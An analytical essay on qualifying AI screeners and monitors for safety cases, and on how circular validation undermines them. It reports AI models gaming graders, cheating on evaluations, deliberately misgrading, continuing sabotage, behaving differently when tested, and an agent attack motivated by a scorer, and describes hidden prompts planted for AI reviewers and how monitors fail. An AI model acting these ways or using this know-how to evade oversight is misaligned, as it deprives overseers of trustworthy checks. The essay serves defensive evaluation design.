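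Human judgments may also overlap less with one another than models' judgments do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The developer needs to know how much a person's errors overlap with a model's, which neither figure measures. It can have people read the dangerous reference transcripts without seeing the screener's verdicts, then count the transcripts that both the people and the screener missed, as it would for two models.

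Logs don't reveal flattery or misleading medical answers, and human reading is slow. It is reasonable to use logs where the behaviour leaves a record and save human reading for behaviours that both models tend to miss on the reference set. A second model is useful for the rest, provided the safety case cites the pair's measured joint miss rate, not the product of their separate miss rates.

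## What if the tool behaves differently when it is being tested?

Every conventional qualification scheme assumes that the tool doesn't react to being qualified. A code checker follows the same instructions whether an engineer is testing it or relying on it, and a balance weighs a reference weight the same way it weighs a customer's sample. None of aviation's 14 objectives at TQL-5 mentions this assumption, because ordinary tools give no reason to doubt it. Language models do give a reason, because the text they receive often contains clues about where it came from.

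The assumption could fail for the transcript screener in three ways:

- The screener recognizes the reference transcripts as a test and treats them differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It requires no intent, because the screener may simply have learned in training to be more suspicious of text that looks staged.
- The screener optimizes its score instead of doing the task. For example, it may have learned to predict which transcripts labellers tend to mark as dangerous. This doesn't require intent either, because training strengthens whatever earned a good score.
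- The screener underperforms selectively when it reviews certain systems, such as models from its own developer. Doing this deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, requires something like intent. A bias can cause the same misses without any.

A transcript the tool misses damages the safety case equally whatever the cause, but intent affects whether testing reveals the problem. A bias should show up in any test that includes the affected cases, while a model that underperforms on purpose may do so only when it predicts that its work won't be checked.

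### Recognizing a test

Most of the evidence concerns models under test, not the tools that review them. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 2.0% of samples from the early version and 20.6% from the late one. In March 2026, OpenAI traced this increase to part of the training of its o3 model. The share rose on tests of the model's conduct but stayed at zero on tests of ability.

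A model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also showed that o3 takes fewer covert actions when it reasons about being evaluated. The training had raised the share of samples with such reasoning from 2.3% to 4.5%, so some of the improvement may have come from o3 recognizing the tests. That share of the improvement was probably small, unless o3 often recognized tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

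Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, but not how often they look for signs of a test or act on them.

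Open models did worse at recognizing tests in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Of 37 models, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts whose format no longer gave the answer away, the best score was 0.622, and some of the stronger models fell to about chance because they had mostly been relying on the format of benchmarks. The paper's measures of awareness were mostly weakly related, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. In that one, models that were better at recognizing tests tended to be less resistant to the framing of safety-related requests.

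The screener's real workload also consists of test transcripts, so recognizing that a transcript comes from a test does no harm. It is a problem if the screener can tell the reference transcripts from the rest. Suppose it catches 98% of dangerous transcripts that look planted and 70% of those that don't. If 80% of the dangerous reference transcripts look planted, its measured sensitivity is about 92%. In real use, where no dangerous transcripts look planted, its sensitivity is 70%. A larger reference set would only make the 92% estimate more precise.

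### Working for the score

A model is "reward-seeking" if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, use this definition whatever the model's motive. To measure the tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses the style:

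$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate when the other authority does}$$

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Across versions of o3 saved before any safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The released o3 had further training, so these results don't describe it directly.

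Working for the score can make a test result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

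| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Even the lowest depends on METR having noticed the cheating.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of similar behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents were taking a hacking test at the time, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so their behaviour may not be typical. An auditing agent with access to a computer might do something comparable, though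 a screener that can only return "flag" or "pass" couldn't. The developer should therefore keep the correct answers and the scoring software on a system separate from the agent's.

Reasoning about graders seems to be rare outside tests. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down. Such reasoning doesn't always improve conduct. During the part of o3's training that OpenAI studied, the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about the same in many tests of conduct, even though the model often reasoned about graders in those tests.

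### Going easy on certain systems

In a test similar to the screener's job, Apollo Research told o3 that it would not be deployed if it was found to have underperformed on purpose, then asked it to grade a transcript in which it had done so. Sometimes o3 graded honestly only because it had worked out that it was being tested. In rare cases, it deliberately gave the wrong grade. The scenario was contrived, but it shows that an AI reviewer can knowingly give a false verdict about a particular system.

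The UK AI Security Institute has looked for something similar in models doing safety research and mostly not found it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models research tasks that the models could quietly do badly. Some tasks involved choosing monitors for another model's traffic, which is much like choosing a screener. An AI grader flagged a few cases of sabotage, but people reviewed a subset and found only false alarms.

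UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of four newer Claude models began any sabotage in 297 scenarios. When the institute started them partway through a task that another model had begun to sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. This matters when one AI tool takes over another's unfinished work. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so the absence of spontaneous sabotage is encouraging but doesn't show how they behave in real use.

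A reviewer can also be lenient without planning to be. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about what the verdict would mean for the model that wrote the answers. In the largest shift, one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of that judge's reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

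This doesn't look like judges protecting other models. The largest shift came when the prompt linked high scores to deployment, while the threat of permanent shutdown lowered the same judge's rate by only 2.3 points. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that includes comparisons with no change. Still, a developer loses nothing by leaving the consequences of a flag out of the screener's prompt.

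*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a larger problem when a model reviews its own work in the same conversation. Judging code in a fresh conversation, the model separated correct from incorrect programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. Merely telling a model that it was the author had little effect. Developers usually test monitors on fixed examples written beforehand, so the tests can miss this bias entirely. The screener should be largely protected because it reads finished transcripts, but an agent that checks its own hazard analysis should do so in a new conversation.

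An average miss rate can hide leniency towards one family of models, so the developer should report the rate separately for each family the screener will review.

### Instructions hidden in the reviewed material

A sound tool can still fail if the material it reviews contains instructions aimed at it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 research manuscripts, online in July 2025, that contained hidden instructions to AI peer reviewers. Some demanded a positive review. Any intent to influence the review comes from whoever wrote the material. People who write safety cases also want good reviews, and a frontier model can produce text addressed to the reviewing tool.

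Such instructions don't always work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried some existing ones in a simple test. The model did not follow a request to leave out negative points. A request for praise made no demonstrable difference because the model praised the paper even without it, which is a separate problem in a reviewer. One small test doesn't show that other instructions would fail.

Some conventional code checkers also follow instructions in the material they check, such as a comment that turns off a rule for one line. The checker's manual lists these comments, so a reviewer can search for them, but nobody can list every sentence that might influence a language model.

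The developer can run the screener on dangerous transcripts with and without text addressed to a reviewer and compare how many it catches. The developer can also have a person review any transcript that contains such text. But the test covers only the kinds of instruction the developer thought of, and human review could be expensive if many of the 10,000 tests deliberately expose the frontier model to malicious instructions.

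### Unannounced tests drawn from real use

Announcing a test can change the result. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their answers, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real also lowered compliance, to 12.2%, so it does not solve the problem. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that every model version trained in the study was more aware of being tested when given a cue that it was being watched.

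Souly and colleagues built more realistic tests by summarizing real tasks their own staff had done with a coding assistant and rerunning them in a simulated environment. When asked to pick the simulation from a pair of transcripts, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the sabotage scenarios were still recognizable because they were more sensitive than ordinary work, which better simulation can't change.

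The screener's developer can use the same method by planting dangerous behaviour in the new model's own transcripts, mixing the altered transcripts into real batches and later asking the screener which ones were altered. The screener sees each transcript in a separate prompt, so it can't notice that a batch contains unusually many dangerous ones, but an auditing agent that works through a whole batch could. The check also assumes that the screener answers honestly.

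### Checks after approval

Regular checks can catch failures that appear only in real use, but fewer detected faults don't necessarily mean a better tool. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. METR says outsiders can't rule this out with a conventional pre-release test, because ruling it out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

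In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, the misbehaviour rate of OpenAI's o3 fell from 95.2% late in its capability training to 0.7% in the released version. The rate at which its written reasoning mentioned graders or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 now behaves well for good reasons or still reasons about graders and oversight without writing it down.

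A screener with fixed weights won't learn from the checks, but its successor might if the vendor trains it on records of them. The developer should keep those records private and compare the screener's verdicts with evidence it can't influence, such as computer logs. These checks still come too late for any safety case that has already relied on a faulty verdict.

### Examining the model's internals

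Researchers can look for evaluation awareness directly with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. Working mostly with small models, Nayan and colleagues rewrote test prompts until the models did worse than chance when asked whether the prompts were tests. Probes still separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. Strengthening or weakening the internal signal that the probes detected changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, while random changes did not.

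A developer could train a probe on the screener's internal activations to tell planted transcripts from real ones. If the probe can separate them, the developer can alter the signal it detects and see whether any verdicts change. The probe's success alone proves little, because it may be detecting a harmless difference in format, and the screener may never use the information. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules it out for most hosted models.

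Training a model to be less aware that it is being tested may not solve the problem. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that lowering this awareness overall is not a reliable goal, because a model can think about a test in several ways that affect its behaviour differently. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against a probe, may only make the model better at avoiding detection. The developer would need a trusted way to tell whether the training had removed the awareness or only made it harder to detect.

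## How can a regime avoid assuming the trustworthiness it is meant to establish?

A developer that uses a probe to find out whether its screener recognizes tests has to trust the probe. If it tests the probe with another tool, it has to trust that tool too. Nobody can test tools forever, so in practice the series either stops at an anchor (a check that the developer accepts without relying on the tool or on the system under assessment) or returns to something that already appeared in it. Developers can easily create such a circle by accident, because the most convenient source of labels, test software and second opinions is often the model under assessment or a closely related model.

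### The circular argument

Written out step by step, a circular case for the frontier model might run as follows:

1. The frontier model did nothing dangerous in its tests, because the screener found nothing dangerous in the transcripts.
2. The screener would have found dangerous behaviour, because it did well on the reference set.
3. Its results on the reference set are correct, because a language model labelled the transcripts and repaired the software that counted the screener's mistakes.
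4. That language model, which was the frontier model itself, did the work honestly and well, because it is safe.

The last step assumes what the developer set out to show. The argument is circular in much the same way if a model related to the frontier model did the work, or if the screener labelled its own reference set.

Circularity doesn't make the conclusion false, but it weakens the evidence, because a dangerous model might have produced the same clean result. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model behaved dangerously somewhere in the tests. A screener with no circular support would miss this 10% of the time. If the model did nothing dangerous, the result is always clean once staff have dismissed the false alarms. By Bayes' rule, a clean result then reduces the chance of danger to

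$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 2.4\%$$

Now suppose a dangerous model had a 50% chance of using its work on the test software to hide its behaviour. It would then have a 55% chance of producing a clean result, so a clean result should lower the developer's estimate only to about 12%. If a dangerous model could always hide its behaviour, the screening would provide no information and the estimate should stay at 20%.

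A blind spot that the model and the screener share has the same effect without any intent. But the fourth step is stronger than necessary. The developer only needs the model to have done this particular piece of work correctly, and a person can often check that.

### Open and hidden circles

A circle is open if the developer discloses that a model helped to assess itself, so that readers can make allowances. Hidden circles are worse, and the developer may not know about them either. Three kinds are likely to be common:

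- Shared developer: the screener and the frontier model have different names, but one company trained both on much the same data. A gap in the data could cause a fault in the frontier model and also keep the screener from noticing it.
- Labels written by a model: contractors who are supposed to label transcripts by hand paste them into a chatbot. The reference set then contains the chatbot's opinions under the contractors' names.
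- Test code written by the model under test: an agent built on the frontier model repairs the program that records transcripts, and the new version drops every run that ends in an error. If dangerous runs tend to crash, the screener never receives them.

Testing the screener more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the faulty recording program, because the screener could catch every dangerous transcript in the reference set and still receive an incomplete set of real ones. Someone has to find out who or what wrote each part of the test.

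### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own evaluations

Anthropic disclosed an unresolved circularity in its February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model and its tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff had used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could use such work to influence the software that measures its capabilities.

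Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed that its standard training was unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The lack of evidence is a circular argument to the extent that the search relied on software or analysis that Opus 4.6 had worked on. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't specify which evaluations the model helped with, so readers can't judge how circular it is. The argument about training doesn't have this problem, but it presumably rests on experience with earlier models, which were less capable and may have been worse at hiding such goals.

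Both reasons concern only the model's goals. A model with no hidden goals can still write a repair that drops failed runs. Anthropic has warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

This circularity probably mattered less for one important decision, whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model's benchmark scores were too high to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on people's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do it with current or near-future tooling. A bug in the test software could not have directly changed the survey answers.

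Human judgment can also be a weak anchor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. A survey of 16 people is open to some of the same objections.

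A weakness in one assessment can also affect the next. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of the model's role in Anthropic's system cards, reports that Opus 4.6 later served as a grader and transcript reviewer in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. If the evidence that Opus 4.6 was a trustworthy grader came from evaluations it had helped to repair, the assessment of Mythos Preview also relies on that circular evidence.

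### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

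According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, such as Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of AI involvement.

Claude therefore rated Claude's contribution. A separate grader prevents the investigating model from grading its own report, but both may misinterpret the records in the same way. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

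The index depends heavily on how well the grader separates AL4 from AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels. If their combined share was 90% and the grader misclassified a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4, the true AL4 figure would be about 19%. The rise since February is harder to explain this way, because the same error rate would have produced a reported figure above 1% in February too, unless less than a tenth of the work was at AL3 then.

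It would be worse for safety if the model understated its role than if it overstated it. The index is meant to show how close AI is to developing its own successors, so an understatement would delay the warning.

Anthropic could check the index by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Other measures don't require asking a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics, including capital's share of spending on AI research and development, which accountants could calculate from invoices and payrolls. This measure is crude because capital's share can also rise when a company spends more on computers just to train larger models.

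Outside evaluators can provide another basis for trust, and Anthropic plans to give several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR has already had extensive access for one assessment. AP (2026) reported the assessment's main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't confirm the 26% figure, which measures the share of work that Claude leads rather than the speed of development.

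In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low. But METR was less reassuring than Anthropic on one point, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers must therefore rely on METR's judgment, which is more independent than a Claude grader's but almost as hard to examine.

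### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known about a similar circle for decades. People often write a compiler in the language that it compiles, so each version of the compiler builds the next. In his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had exploited this:

1. He changed the source code of the Unix C compiler so that it would recognize the login program and add a secret way in.
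2. He made a second change so that the compiler would recognize its own source code and put both changes into any new compiler it built.
3. He compiled this source code once, then removed both changes from it.

From then on, the source code of the login program and the compiler showed no sign of tampering, but every compiler descended from the corrupted one was corrupted too. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Karger and Schell had described the possibility ten years earlier, in a security review of an operating system for the US Air Force.

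An engineer might test a suspect compiler by having it rebuild itself from its source code and checking that the result is identical. A corrupted compiler also passes, because it reproduces its own corruption exactly. Checking a screener against labels it wrote has the same flaw.

Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral that people can't trust code unless they wrote all of it themselves. Thompson added that he could have attacked the hardware's built-in instructions instead, where the change would have been even harder to find.

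### Wheeler's answer

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a method of detecting such attacks from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It requires a second compiler, which can be quite different from the suspect one as long as it can compile the suspect's source code. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built by an earlier run of the same source code, it works like this:

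1. Compile the suspect's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code differs from the suspect's, because a different program generated it, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
2. Compile the same source code again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted, it and the new compiler do the same job. Given the same source code, they must produce the same output, so the files in the last step are identical. If the suspect compiler is corrupted, it contains instructions that aren't in its source code. Unless the second compiler happened to add the same instructions, the rebuilt version lacks them and the files differ.

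Wheeler also covers the case where a different program, the "parent", built the suspect compiler. The second compiler first compiles the parent's source code, and the resulting program compiles the suspect's source code. This can break larger circular dependencies, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java that each build the other.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions, and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupted. He recommends first checking that the suspect compiler can rebuild itself. In his experience, this check often fails for reasons unrelated to tampering, such as incomplete records of the original build.

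The method still requires some trust. The second compiler, the computers and the comparison program must not contain anything that affects the result. The compiler being tested must also be deterministic. The method shows only that this compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code to check for anything malicious.

These assumptions are much easier to defend than trust in the suspect compiler. The second compiler can be slow, lack most features and even be malicious in ways that don't affect the test. Engineers can choose a small one that is easier to verify, or repeat the test with several so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in compatible ways.

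### Why exact comparison fails for language models

Wheeler's comparison works because a compiler's source code completely determines what it should produce. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its training data together with the program that trained it. In principle, a developer could retrain the screener on separately built software and compare the weights, but large training runs are expensive and developers can rarely reproduce them bit for bit. Even a perfect match would show only that the weights came from that data. Nobody can learn which dangerous transcripts a model will pass by reading its training data, as an engineer can learn what a compiler will do by reading its source code.

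The developer could compare verdicts instead of weights, but then a difference no longer proves that something is wrong. If two honest screeners each err independently on 2% of 10,000 transcripts, they will disagree on about 392. If one also passed 20 dangerous transcripts on purpose, the total would rise to about 410. That increase is no bigger than the usual random variation between batches.

Exact comparison remains useful for the ordinary software around the screener. For example, two engineers can each independently write a program that counts the screener's mistakes, and their totals must match. A bit-by-bit comparison of weight files can also confirm that the developer is using the same model it tested.

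### Ways to end the regress

Aviation ends the chain of qualification by convention at TQL-5, where the programs that test a tool don't need to be qualified. This is reasonable when engineers wrote those programs and can tell whether the results make sense. For the screener, the same convention would let the frontier model write the test software without being qualified for that job.

A reference set that people labelled without help from a model is a more secure place to end the chain of validation. People make mistakes, are expensive and may be unable to judge the hardest cases, such as a subtle flaw in a long program. But their mistakes can at least be measured, because two people can label the same transcripts separately and the developer can plant cases with known answers.

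The tool being qualified must not choose which cases people see. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and that people receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Those 50 reveal almost nothing about what the system failed to flag, so a random sample of unflagged transcripts would be a better basis for judging the system.

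Another way to stop is to compare many imperfect tools and trust them where they agree, much as accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Statisticians can even estimate error rates from agreement alone. If two screeners are equally accurate and err independently on a share $e$ of transcripts, they agree on a share

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If two screeners make errors independently and at the same rate, agreement on 96.1% of transcripts implies that each has an error rate of 2%. But language models' errors are usually correlated. Suppose both screeners also get another 5% of transcripts wrong in the same way. Their agreement rises slightly, to 96.3%, so the estimated error rate falls to 1.9%, while the true rate is 6.9%. Disagreements between tools are useful for finding transcripts that people should read, but agreement can't be the basis for trusting the tools without some evidence from outside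 the group.

The developer can also check the output directly, but this ends the regress only when checking the output is much simpler than producing it. That is true of a formal proof but not of the screener's passes.

### The validation ladder

In a validation ladder, people validate the first tool, that tool validates a second, the second validates a third, and so on. This is appealing when models improve every few months and labelling is slow. As in a chain of calibrations, every link adds some uncertainty.

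Suppose people establish that the first screener gives the wrong verdict on at most 2% of transcripts. The developer accepts a newer screener if the two disagree on at most 2% of similar transcripts, then repeats this four more times. If a newer screener is wrong about a transcript, either its predecessor was wrong about that transcript too or the two disagreed about it. Therefore, if $e_k$ is the error rate of screener $k$ and $d_k$ is the share of transcripts on which it disagrees with its successor,

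$$e_{k+1} \le e_k + d_k$$

After five steps,

$$e_6 \le 0.02 + 5 \times 0.02 = 0.12$$

The sixth screener is therefore wrong on at most 12% of transcripts. This bound holds even if the screeners' errors aren't independent, so it is more dependable than multiplying their miss rates. It is also only slightly above the 10.9% error rate that would result if the disagreements fell on transcripts at random.

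The sixth screener could also be perfect, if the disagreements were corrections of old mistakes. The disagreement rate doesn't show whether a newer screener is better or worse, but people can tell by reading the transcripts on which it disagrees with its predecessor. With a 2% disagreement rate on a test set of 2,000 transcripts, that means reading 40 transcripts per step, which takes about seven hours. If the newer screener was right in at least half of the disagreements at each step, the error rate on the test set never rises. The check can't catch mistakes that every screener on the ladder makes, because those never cause a disagreement.

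For rare dangers, the developer has to apply the limits to dangerous transcripts alone, because otherwise a screener that passes everything could easily climb the ladder. The developer also has to estimate the rates from samples. By the formula for planted faults, showing with 95% confidence that one rate is below 2% takes 149 dangerous transcripts with no error or disagreement. Showing with 95% confidence that all six rates are below 2% takes about 237 for each test.

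The bound holds only for transcripts like those in the tests, which is a serious limitation. If the first screener can still judge the new transcripts, the developer can compare the sixth screener directly with it and doesn't need a ladder. A 2% disagreement rate would then limit the error to 4%. The developer needs a ladder when the first screener can't judge the new transcripts. For instance, people may have validated the first screener on short conversations, while the sixth has to read the logs of an agent that worked for two days. But the original 2% doesn't apply to those logs, so the 12% bound doesn't apply either.

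A developer could work up to the logs by validating each screener on transcripts slightly longer than the last. Each step would assume that a screener validated at one length is about as accurate at the next. People can test that assumption by labelling a few of the longer transcripts at each step, but if they can't label them, the validation no longer rests on human labels.

### Draw the dependencies

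The developer should diagram what the evidence depends on, listing each claim, tool, data set and program and drawing an arrow from each item to whatever it relies on. The support is circular if following the arrows leads back to an item already on the path or to the model under assessment. A related model should be treated as the model under assessment unless the developer has measured how far the two models' errors overlap. The diagram should contain no circular support, and the developer should name every item that is accepted without support from anything else in it.

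Aviation already requires part of this record at the levels above TQL-5. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that a tool's qualification plan should describe how any supporting tools that require it will be qualified. An AI developer should make the same record for every evidence tool, including those it treats as TQL-5.

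For the screener, the result might look like this:

| Item | What it relies on | How the developer removes the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the frontier model did nothing dangerous | The screener's passes and a complete set of transcripts | No loop at this step |
| The screener's passes | Its results on the reference set | No loop at this step |
| Results on the reference set | The labels and the program that counts mistakes | No loop at this step |
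| Labels | A first draft by the frontier model's predecessor, which staff corrected | People label the transcripts again without seeing the draft |
| Program that counts mistakes | A repair by the frontier model | An engineer writes a second program by hand, and the totals must match exactly |
| Complete set of transcripts | A recording program that the frontier model edited | Staff compare the transcripts with computer logs that the model could not change |

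Every path in a finite diagram without loops has an end, and whatever is there is an anchor, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Here the anchors are the people who labelled the transcripts, the engineer's program and the computer logs. The safety case should name each one, state which cases it covers and give its error rate if anyone has measured it. The description should be specific enough to assess, such as "Two employees labelled 600 transcripts separately and agreed on 94%" rather than "Expert review".

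The rule needs to forbid only unchecked help from the frontier model. If people or independent software fully check a piece of the model's work, the evidence relies on the check rather than on the model. Banning all help would be simpler, but it is hardly realistic at a company where AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development.

If a developer finishes and freezes the test software before training the frontier model, the model can't have influenced it. The loop in the Opus 4.6 evaluations arose when staff had to make urgent repairs, so the developer should also decide beforehand who may make such repairs and who must review them.

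If a piece of evidence still relies on the trustworthiness it is meant to establish when the safety case is due, the developer should claim only what the case would support without that evidence.
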